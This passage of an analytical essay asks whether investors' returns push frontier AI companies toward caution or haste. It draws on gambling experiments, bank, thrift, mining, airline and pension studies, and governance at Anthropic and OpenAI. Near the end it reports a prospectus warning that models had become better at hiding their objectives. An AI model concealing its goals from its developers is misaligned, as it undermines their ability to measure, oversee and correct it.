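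People gambled most when the winner took everything, even though the extra spread cost them money and didn't raise their average score. This counts against the idea that a wide spread of returns makes people careful. But the standard deviation doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the second division has a slightly wider spread than the third and yet led to less gambling. This is probably because the second division penalizes only the player who comes last. When the winner takes everything, coming last is no worse than coming second, so a player loses little if a gamble fails. A frontier AI company's investors are in a similar position if second place is worth nothing.

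The differences were much smaller than theory predicted. Risk-neutral players should have bought 10 under the first division and none under the others. The experiment also had no equivalent of ruin. A wide spread could make players lose their place in the ranking, but they couldn't win the prize and then lose it through their own carelessness.

Competition can even lead people to take risks that reduce their chance of winning. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes an experiment in which 192 Norwegian students started each round with 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery. Each bet had a 20% chance of paying back four times the stake and otherwise lost. Whoever finished with the most units won a cash prize. It was always best to bet nothing. In a group of four, someone who bets less than the other three wins whenever all three lose their bets, which has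 a 51% chance of happening, compared with the 20% chance that any single bet pays off.

Students bet 17.8 units on average against one rival and 36.7 against three. The prize was 50 kroner for two players and 100 for four, so players who all behaved alike could expect 25 kroner either way. The four-player game therefore had a wider spread of winnings with the same expected value, but it also had more rivals, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the extra risk students took. When four-player groups also learned how many units each round's winner had, average bets rose to about 50.

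*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) gives a reason to be careful with all these results. In its experiment, 240 students watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one, four times a second, with falls more likely than rises. They could stop it at any time. In the contest, the player with the higher final number won €1.50. In a solo version, a higher final number gave a better chance of the same prize, so the best choice was to stop at once. When the number had a 47% chance of rising at each step, students let it run in 82% of contests and 79% of solo games. When the chance was 34%, they let it run in 26% of contests and 36% of solo games. Some people evidently gamble for small prizes because they enjoy it or misjudge the odds, and without a solo version, researchers could wrongly attribute that gambling to competition.

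Embrey and colleagues also describe earlier work in which players who were behind took more risk. In one investment experiment, students who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, while leaders preferred assets with a small chance of a large loss. In another, finance professionals took more risk when they competed for a prize, and also when they only saw how they ranked. The laboratory evidence that trailing players take more risk is stronger than the AI-race experiments alone suggest. There is less evidence on unequal prizes, but it points toward more risk-taking.

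### How to test the argument directly

In the AI race, people risked a few pounds over about twenty minutes. Nobody had investors to answer to, and a setback hurt only the winner. Larger stakes would help, but the experiment mainly lacks a treatment that changes the spread of the prize while keeping its expected value fixed. Researchers could add one by changing only what the winner receives.

| Treatment | Winner's prize | Expected prize |
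|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 units | 100 |
| All-or-nothing | 1,000 units with a 10% chance, otherwise nothing | 100 |
| Large and steady | 200 units | 200 |

The draw for the 1,000 units, worth £20 at the July exchange rate, would take place after the race. Players who cared only about expected value would then behave identically in the first two treatments. If people chose Safe more often in the all-or-nothing treatment, the spread itself would be making them careful, whereas more Unsafe choices would mean it was raising their appetite for risk.

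The third treatment tests whether a larger prize makes people more careful. The 10% risk setting suits this test best because the right choice for a leader changes with the size of the prize. In the nine-round example, the second Unsafe choice raises the winner's average payoff by 0.1 units when the prize is 100 but lowers it by 1 unit when the prize is 200. A solo version of each treatment would show how much of the gambling is unrelated to the rival.

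One complication is that players keep their round earnings even if the draw fails. Risk-averse players in the all-or-nothing treatment might therefore choose Unsafe to make sure of earning something, as in the earlier example of a small sure gain. A second version could apply the draw to everything a player earns, with a 10% chance of multiplying it by ten and a 90% chance of losing it. This is closer to the situation of a frontier AI company, which gets most of the gain from haste only if it succeeds.

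The study would need to be larger than the July one, with about 135 people in each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between the 10% and 60% settings. The two-player versions would need more people because paired players influence each other. Telling some players halfway through that the draw had failed would test whether bad news makes people reckless.

To study harm to outsiders, researchers could give a bystander £2 at the start of each race. A setback would wipe out the winner's earnings in some races and only the bystander's £2 in others. If a large prize made players careful only when the winner's earnings were at risk, they would be protecting the prize and not the bystander.

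## Evidence from banks, airlines and other industries

Outsiders rarely learn how much an AI company spends on safety or why that amount changes from year to year, so there is hardly any direct evidence on how investors' returns affect it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a wider "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, writes in a foreword that risk management still has "significant evidence gaps".

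Economists have used decades of records on profits, debts and accidents at banks, airlines, mines and factories to study whether companies take more care when they have more to lose, and less care when they are failing.

### Banks with valuable charters

An American bank needs a charter from the government, and the charter is worth more when few rivals compete for the same customers. This charter value is the same as the franchise value in the earlier banking model. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether growing competition had made charters less valuable and so led banks to buy riskier assets and hold less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. According to Furlong and Kwan's (2005) summary in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Keeley found that measures of bank risk rose as charter values fell in the 1960s and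 1970s.

Later researchers got mixed results. Jie Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, counts one study that agreed with Keeley, two whose results depended on the years chosen, and one in which well-capitalized banks did not behave as the theory predicts. Furlong and Kwan followed American banks from 1986 to 2003. Banks with high charter values clearly took less risk in the early years, when charters were worth little on average. The link weakened later, though charters had become much more valuable. In a preliminary draft, Furlong and Kwan explain this by arguing that stricter capital rules and more watchful bond investors were already restraining the banks. If they are right, a valuable future reduces risk-taking most at a company with few other restraints.

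Part of the disagreement comes from the way economists measure franchise value. They usually compare a bank's market value with the value of the assets in its accounts. But the market value also includes the benefit of government deposit insurance, which is worth more to the owners of a risky bank. Bad loans are a separate problem. They lower the market value and also count as a sign of risk, so a bank that was merely unlucky can look like one that gambled because it had little to lose.

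### Gambling by savings and loans

Savings and loans, or thrifts, are banks that mainly lend to home buyers. Hundreds of them failed in the 1980s, and they became the standard example of gambling for resurrection. The federal government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money from a thrift that was taking wild risks.

Jie Gan studied 259 thrifts in Texas, where a collapse in the oil price in 1986 and a change in tax law brought down the property market. The crash wiped out the thrifts' current profits for reasons they couldn't control, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. Gan measured risk by a thrift's direct investment in property development and by its brokered deposits, money that brokers collected from savers across the country and that thrifts could attract only by paying high interest.

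| Share of a thrift's assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Rest of the US, 1984 | Rest of the US, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment in property, average | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits, average | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |
| Brokered deposits, gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 11.8 points | 24.4 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

As the last row shows, Texas thrifts with good prospects tended to cut their risks after the crash, while those with poor prospects tended to increase them. Gan estimated each thrift's prospects from its earlier profits, its number of local competitors and similar facts. Among city thrifts that survived, those with prospects one standard deviation better were about 12 percentage points less likely to have increased the share of their assets in property.

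This is good evidence that bad news makes companies with poor prospects reckless, but it has limits. Gan found no statistically significant link between franchise value and risk outside the crash years. Franchise value also did not predict which thrifts would fail. Five of the 14 largest thrifts failed, compared with a tenth of the whole sample, and owners of very large thrifts may have expected the government to rescue them.

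A thrift's risk-taking also depended on whether it was a mutual, owned by its depositors, or had shareholders. In *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry* (1997), Benjamin Esty found that thrifts with shareholders had more variable profits, and that mutuals invested more in risky assets after converting to stock. Gan's results partly agree with Esty's. Mutuals were less likely to increase their brokered deposits, but not significantly less likely to increase their property investments.

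Esty's finding is relevant to OpenAI's move from capped profits to ordinary stock, because converting a thrift also gave its owners a claim with no upper limit. However, thrifts chose whether to convert, and those already planning to enter riskier businesses had more reason to convert. A converted thrift's new shareholders could also take risks with insured deposits, which no AI company has.

### When hurrying becomes more profitable

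The findings in the bank studies all depend on future profits. High profits today can have the opposite effect, as Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in American metal mines. World metal prices change for reasons unrelated to safety at any one mine. When prices rose, injury rates and violations of safety regulations increased substantially. But when mines received extra cash without a rise in the value of their output, injuries fell.

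Charles and colleagues attribute the difference to lost digging time. Cash helps a mine pay for safety, but when metal is expensive, the mine loses more revenue for each hour it spends on safety instead of digging.

The decision rule for a hasty release gives a similar answer. Suppose a mine is worth 100 and earns 10 a year. A shortcut would raise this year's earnings by a tenth but carry a 1% chance of closing the mine for good.

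| Price of metal | Value of the mine | Gain from the shortcut | Gain needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 1.0 | 1.01 | Refuse |
| 50% higher for one year | 105 | 1.5 | 1.06 | Accept |
| 50% higher forever | 150 | 1.5 | 1.52 | Refuse |

A temporary boom makes the shortcut more attractive because it raises this year's earnings by 50% but the mine's total value by only 5%. A permanent boom raises both by 50%, so it doesn't change the decision. Charles and colleagues used short-term price changes, which are closer to the temporary boom.

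Similarly, a surge in demand for a new AI model could make a company rush its tests, even while its share price is rising and its owners have more to lose.

### Troubled companies that became more cautious

Outside banking, many companies in financial trouble take fewer risks. *How Costly is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?* (Andrade and Kaplan, 1998) studied 31 companies that had borrowed heavily in buyouts and then struggled to pay. It estimated that the trouble cost 10% to 20% of a company's value, but found no sign of large or unusually risky investments. But these were sound businesses with too much debt, so their owners may still have had plenty to protect.

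Members of a company pension plan are owed fixed payments, much like lenders, as *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy* (Anantharaman and Lee, 2014) points out. The owners of a failing company could therefore put the pension money into shares, keep the benefit if the shares rose, and leave the members or a public insurer with the loss if they fell. *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (Rauh, 2009) found mostly the opposite. Companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded plans put more of their pension money into cash and government debt, while stronger companies put more into shares. The same pattern appeared within individual companies over time.

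*Risk shifting in pension investment* disputes this conclusion. It argues that gambling pays only if the company is in distress and its plan is also severely underfunded, and its data are consistent with gambling in those cases. There was less gambling in Britain, where riskier plans pay more for pension insurance.

The most precise measure of risk comes from oil and gas drilling. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected the accounts of 184 American companies, which must report spending on exploratory wells separately from spending on wells in proven fields. About 26% of the exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of the others. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its size, the share of its spending that went to exploratory wells fell by 8.5% of the average share. Companies also cut exploration in the years before bankruptcy.

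A company might borrow more because it already plans to take fewer risks, so Gilje also looked at the price crashes of 1998 and 2008. He compared companies that had started with similar debts but owned different mixes of oil and gas. In Gilje's 2015 working paper, the estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% for the companies that the crashes hit hardest, and from 4% to 18% for the others. The companies hit hardest also cut exploration more. The cuts were largest among companies with short-term debt, bank debt or strict financial covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet to avoid default.

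Lenders could see the risky wells that Gilje studied. In *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, Chen and Duchin found that heavily indebted oil companies did not invest in riskier physical projects after the oil price fell in 2014. They did buy many more risky financial assets, such as shares and mortgage-backed securities, which were less visible to lenders and less restricted by covenants. So companies in trouble may avoid the risks that lenders watch and take others instead.

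Debt can also lead a company to rush its projects. *Drilling and Debt* examines individual projects at 69 oil and gas companies and finds that heavily indebted companies completed projects early, at the expense of long-run returns. They did so especially before renegotiating their loans, apparently because finished wells made better collateral. Such a company could look cautious by Gilje's measure even while sacrificing long-run returns.

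Two broader studies support risk-shifting more directly. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk-Shifting* reports that companies' operating risk rose significantly after they issued debt, and rose more at those with low credit ratings. Gilje also cites a 2008 study by Eisdorfer in which distressed companies invested more when markets were volatile. Neither study measures the riskiness of particular projects as directly as the drilling data do, so I would not give them more weight than Gilje's result. Overall, though, the evidence suggests that troubled companies gamble mainly when their owners have almost nothing left and nobody is watching closely.

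### Financial strain and accidents

Safety work is easy to cut when money is short. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose profit margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher in one year had 7.4% fewer accidents in the next. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, this would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

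That estimate was only marginally significant, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. Good management therefore probably doesn't explain both the high profits and the safe flights. The same rise in margin went with roughly 20% fewer accidents at small airlines and 13% fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines the estimate was 5% fewer, and the true effect could easily be zero. Rose couldn't tell whether the cause was a shortage of cash, limited liability or a weaker concern for reputation.

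Airlines in the deepest trouble may behave differently from those that are merely short of profit. A 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues found that more debt went with more accidents only at airlines whose debts already exceeded their assets, which is where limited liability should matter most. But according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen's analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when they did much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

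Madsen's result suggests that the danger is greatest when a company is close to its target and a small saving could help reach it. Research on other industries suggests the same. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found more workplace injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, perhaps because the new owners cared less about short-term results.

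The largest study of company finances and workplace injuries, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), covers 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. For a company with the average injury rate, that is about two more injuries a year for every thousand employees.

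Dangerous factories might find it easier to borrow, since heavy machinery makes good collateral. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash but had no obvious connection with safety: a tax holiday on foreign profits in 2004, the credit crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the oil price. The oil test used factories and other sites that belonged to oil producers but did not produce oil. Across the three events, a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow implied 8% to 12% fewer injuries. The oil test covered only 19 affected companies. An unseen difference between companies could still explain part of any single result, but it is unlikely to explain all three.

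Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The federal Chemical Safety Board partly blamed BP's decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Other researchers have found that product recalls and deaths at Chinese coal mines were also more common at companies with more debt. In an earlier study, however, Filer and Golbe found that indebted companies had fewer safety violations. But that study was small, and companies can cut spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

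Lenders who restrain financial gambles can make these accidents more likely. When a company breaks a loan covenant, its lenders gain the power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increased after such violations because the lenders pressed for lower costs. Gilje found that strict covenants were associated with less risky drilling. The two results are compatible because a lender wants the company to survive and repay, and cutting a safety budget may seem to help. An AI company under pressure from its lenders might likewise both cancel a speculative data center and shorten its safety tests.

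### Pay that rewards a wider spread

Few of these studies come close to testing whether a wide spread of returns, by itself, changes behavior. Research on managers' pay addresses the question more directly. Stock options are worth more when the share price is more volatile, so a manager who holds many of them benefits from a wider spread of returns.

In *Managerial Incentives and Risk-Taking* (2006), Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured how much an American chief executive's wealth would grow if the company's share price became more volatile. Executives with more to gain from volatility ran companies that spent more on research, spent less on buildings and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business and borrowed more. However, a board may choose such pay because the company already has risky opportunities, so the pay may not have caused the risk-taking. Coles and colleagues tried to allow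 for this statistically, but that is hard to do convincingly.

Two later teams used better tests and got different results. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) used a 2005 accounting change that made options less attractive to companies for reasons unrelated to risk. Companies granted far fewer options afterward, but there was little evidence that their investments or finances became safer. Shue and Townsend (2017) used multi-year pay plans that gave some executives a sudden increase in options on a schedule set years earlier. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by about 3% to 4%, mostly because the company borrowed more.

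I read this as moderate evidence that a payoff that improves with the spread of outcomes makes people seek more spread, and evidence against the idea that it makes them careful. But the evidence concerns options, which protect their holder from losses. An executive who already owns valuable shares has more to lose if the company fails. The extra risk in Shue and Townsend's study also came mainly from borrowing, so the study doesn't show that these executives cut safety work.

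### Harm to people outside the company

Workers and passengers deal directly with the company, so they can ask for higher pay or choose another airline if it is unsafe. Owners therefore bear some of the cost of accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. Even so, financial strain was associated with more injuries. A stranger harmed by an AI model can't respond in these ways, so there is even less reason to expect the company's owners to protect that person.

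Pollution gives a more direct test. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries affected by the decision with unaffected ones. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the affected subsidiaries, mainly because they invested less in pollution controls. The parent companies' prospects had hardly changed, except that they would pay less if their subsidiaries harmed other people.

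The pollution evidence is the best here that owners respond to the part of the damage they must pay for, although pollution is routine and fairly predictable, while a catastrophic AI accident would be rare and much larger. The savings and loan crisis also fits. Taxpayers, many of whom had never dealt with a failed thrift, eventually paid about $124 billion toward the cleanup, according to economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

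### How a frontier AI company differs from a bank or an airline

The bank studies support a link between high expected value and caution, at least after a shock. They provide little evidence about spread, because a profitable local bank is usually a steady company. The evidence on spread comes from studies of stock options, thrifts that converted to stock ownership and heavily indebted companies, where the owners or managers were at least partly protected from losses. None of these studies compares two companies with the same expected value, one steady and one all-or-nothing. The experiment proposed earlier would make that comparison, but researchers probably can't make it from company records, because a company's expected value and spread usually change together.

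Banks can also raise money from insured depositors, which AI companies can't do. Texas thrifts could fund their gambles this way, and the depositors had no reason to ask how their money was being used. A failing AI company would have to persuade lenders, cloud providers or new shareholders, who could lose everything and would want to know what they were funding. That should make gambling for resurrection harder, though less so for a company with as much cash as Anthropic, which could gamble for a long time before it needed outside funding.

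The comparison with airlines depends on why Rose found so little effect at the largest ones. If large companies are safer in bad years because they can always raise money, the finding is reassuring about Anthropic and OpenAI. But Rose also suggests that federal inspectors may have watched the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less room to cut back on safety. As Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026, most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, so an AI company would have more room to cut back than a large airline did. I can't see how to decide between the two explanations with Rose's data.

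Most of the companies in this research were also older and steadier than a frontier AI company. Cohn and Wardlaw studied companies with publicly traded shares or debt, as did Gilje, so we can learn little from their results about young companies funded by venture capital. A result from a factory whose profits vary by a few percentage points may not hold for a company whose revenue grew fourteenfold in a year.

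Finally, airlines have accidents often enough for economists to study them statistically. Rose's data include nearly a thousand, most of them not fatal, but her main estimate was still only marginally significant. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and the accidents that matter most have not happened. A regulator would have to wait for hundreds of AI accidents to get statistics as good as Rose's.

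## Who controls the decisions and what investors say they watch

The argument for caution assumes that the people running a company act in its investors' financial interests. But outside shareholders can't choose who runs Anthropic or OpenAI, so their appetite for risk matters only if they can influence the leaders in some other way.

### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic sold Class A shares to the public, and each carries one vote. Its seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries no right to any money but has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. That leaves 49.9% for all the Class A shares together, however many there are. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus warns Class A shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote.

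Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If all seven did so, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast more than half the votes.

The founders don't choose most of the board, though. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Weiss says that, in general, outsiders given this kind of control have less reason than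 founders to put profit first but also know less about the technology, so they may miss a danger or block a harmless product.

The founders can remove the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing. Outside investors could not remove the trust unless every founder agreed.

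Ordinary shareholders would gain influence in two situations. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A votes. The share also disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, the trust would elect most of the directors.

Investors have become used to such terms. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The most sought-after companies find it easiest to refuse votes to their investors, so this difference doesn't mean that giving shareholders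 less power makes a company more valuable.

### Votes at OpenAI

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its formal controller has clearly been the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

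The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake, unlike Anthropic's trustees. Its 26% of OpenAI would be worth about $325 billion at the reported $1.25 trillion valuation, if new shares haven't diluted it. The argument for caution therefore still applies more strongly to the Foundation than to the outside shareholders, as it did under the old profit cap.

A large stake can also make commercial success harder to turn down. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has kept some of these directors separate from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

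### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board also had full formal control under the earlier structure. It tried to use that control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with its members, and no investor had the right to reverse the dismissal.

In Weiss's account, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, then announced that Altman would join it to lead a new AI team. Almost all OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero. Within five days the board had reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had backed his removal lost their seats.

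People still disagree about how much of this the investors caused. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk alleged that Altman picked the new directors himself and that Microsoft approved them. A commenter on the 2024 forum post *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* thought Microsoft's power came from its ability to hire OpenAI's staff and rebuild OpenAI's products as its own property. OpenAI also needed more of Microsoft's money, and future investors would be watching how it treated the current ones. The same discussion includes the view that talented staff had more power than capital.

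The effects of the employees' threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to hire them are hard to separate. The offer made the threat more credible, and it was powerful because so many employees seemed ready to accept it. Employees also held claims on OpenAI's future profits, so some of their support for Altman may have been financially motivated.

An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence that investors would overturn a decision to delay a dangerous model, but it suggests that they will fight to save a company from ruin, since OpenAI might have been worth very little without its staff. That fits the argument for caution, although here the threat to the company's value came from the board, whose job was to keep the company careful.

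### How investors can press a careful board

Weiss gives an example of how investor pressure could sway a board that wants only what is best for society. A start-up can release a product as it is or first add a safety feature that would make the product worth 10 more to society but less profitable. Its only investor threatens to close the company by withdrawing all funding unless the start-up releases the product immediately.

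| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the board does if it is free to choose | What it does under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing | Lets the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases | Releases without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the board gives in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product. So an investor has the most power over people who believe the world would be worse off without their company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to believe something like this. In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR, he argued that not building advanced AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave its development to authoritarian governments.

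An investor's threat to withhold funding works only if the company can't find money elsewhere. Venture funds make the threat more likely to work by paying in stages, so a start-up has to keep returning for more. The start-up can approach other funds, but they may take the first fund's refusal as a bad sign.

The 2024 forum post is more doubtful about investors' power. Companies that ignore profit tend to run out of money in the long run, but investors often fail to prevent terrible decisions in the short run, as when they didn't stop the cryptocurrency exchange FTX from going bankrupt. Investors may therefore have a lot of influence over which AI companies exist in five years, but very little over whether one of them releases a particular model next week.

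### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private sale. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the public offering for individual investors. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own listing in June, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans.

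Anthropic priced its shares at $83. They closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The next day they closed at $88.91.

With this money, Anthropic is much less exposed to the kind of threat in Weiss's example. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but they can't take back the money the company has raised.

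Suppliers have more leverage. Anthropic's amended prospectus put its computing commitments at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The proceeds of the listing and the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz had counted beforehand would together cover a little more than a quarter of that. Anthropic must pay for the rest out of future revenue or new funding. If a major supplier held back computing power, Anthropic might have to delay its next model or turn away customers, however much cash it had.

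### Investors who want technology and customers

Some of these suppliers are also shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock when Anthropic went public and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and has offered a loan to help pay for it. Google had conditionally agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing, and its share purchase reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, so any power they have over Anthropic's decisions comes mainly from these business relationships.

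Corporate investors were already central to the industry in 2023. Deals that included them provided 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups that year, up to mid-October, according to figures that Weiss cites. The corporate share itself was smaller, because other investors in those deals provided some of the money. Weiss also cites a 2021 survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% of which put financial aims ahead of strategic ones. Strategic aims include getting early access to technology, creating demand for the investor's own products and learning about a market before entering it. Both figures are quite old and there seem to be no newer equivalents, but the purchases by Google and Broadcom suggest that suppliers still have strategic reasons to invest.

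An AI company's failure may not be a total loss for an investor with strategic aims. In 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly hired employees from the struggling start-ups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection, and licensed their technology. A large technology company that had invested in such a start-up could get much of what it wanted even if the shares did badly. Its possible returns would be less spread out than those of a purely financial investor with the same shares.

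A supplier can also favor a release that ordinary shareholders would refuse. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of the steady company from the earlier examples and expects a profit of 20 from selling it computing power. If the AI company waits, the stake is worth 10, so the cloud company's total is 30. The hasty release has a 10% chance of ruining the AI company and lowers the average value of the stake to 9.72. But if the release succeeds, the profit on computing power rises to 23, which averages 20.7 after allowing for the chance of ruin. The cloud company favors the release because it raises its average total to 30.42.

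If success raised the profit on computing to only 22, the total would fall to 29.52, and the cloud company would prefer to wait. It would lose a valuable customer if the AI company were ruined, so it also has some reason for caution. But its choice depends mostly on what it can sell, not on the spread of returns on its shares.

These arrangements can also spread financial losses. If demand for AI fell sharply, a supplier might lose sales, the value of its shares and the money it had lent, all at once. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that people who own no AI stocks would also bear some of the risks of a downturn.

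### What investors say worries them

Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (September 2026) reports that existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, rarely comes up in investors' discussions of AI companies. When Axios asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. Warnings about powerful AI may help sales, because companies and governments will want to buy AI to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied, and that some investors feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute their own.

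Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more worried about operational or security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. A failure like that can make owners careful even if the company survives it. If a release has a 1% chance of cutting a $1.5 trillion company's value by a fifth, the expected loss to shareholders is $3 billion.

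Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said the company might become less able to measure how well its models follow their intended goals, because the models had become better at hiding their objectives. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

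Investors could take the danger seriously and still have no financial reason to ask about it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, whatever shares people own. That reduces the average value of a $100 share and of $100 in government bonds by the same 10%, so it gives investors no reason to swap one for the other. They may badly want Anthropic to reduce the danger, but selling their shares wouldn't do that, and they don't have enough votes to insist on it.

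Some investors did object. SOC Investment Group, which often presses companies over labor rights and executive pay, published a letter urging caution about the offering. But all these statements predate Anthropic's listing, and the Axios article quotes only a few people. In early December 2026 there seemed to be no published survey of Anthropic's new shareholders and no shareholder proposal on safety. The founders could defeat such a proposal anyway. Analysts' questions about the company's quarterly results should eventually provide better evidence.

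### Whether a share price makes a company careful

A listing could make Anthropic safer by making it more open. Aprill points out that it is hard to judge how well AI companies govern themselves when they don't have to publish much. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its losses, commitments and risks, and it must now report regularly. If a serious failure becomes public, its share price can fall within minutes. Amodei said at the listing that the money strengthened the company's resolve to take as long as it needed to make its systems safe, and that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

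Tallarita told NPR he expects that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company to be less cautious. Anthropic may spend its first years as a public company asking shareholders for patience while it burns through billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. That test is sensible given the earlier finding that companies had more workplace injuries when they just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts.

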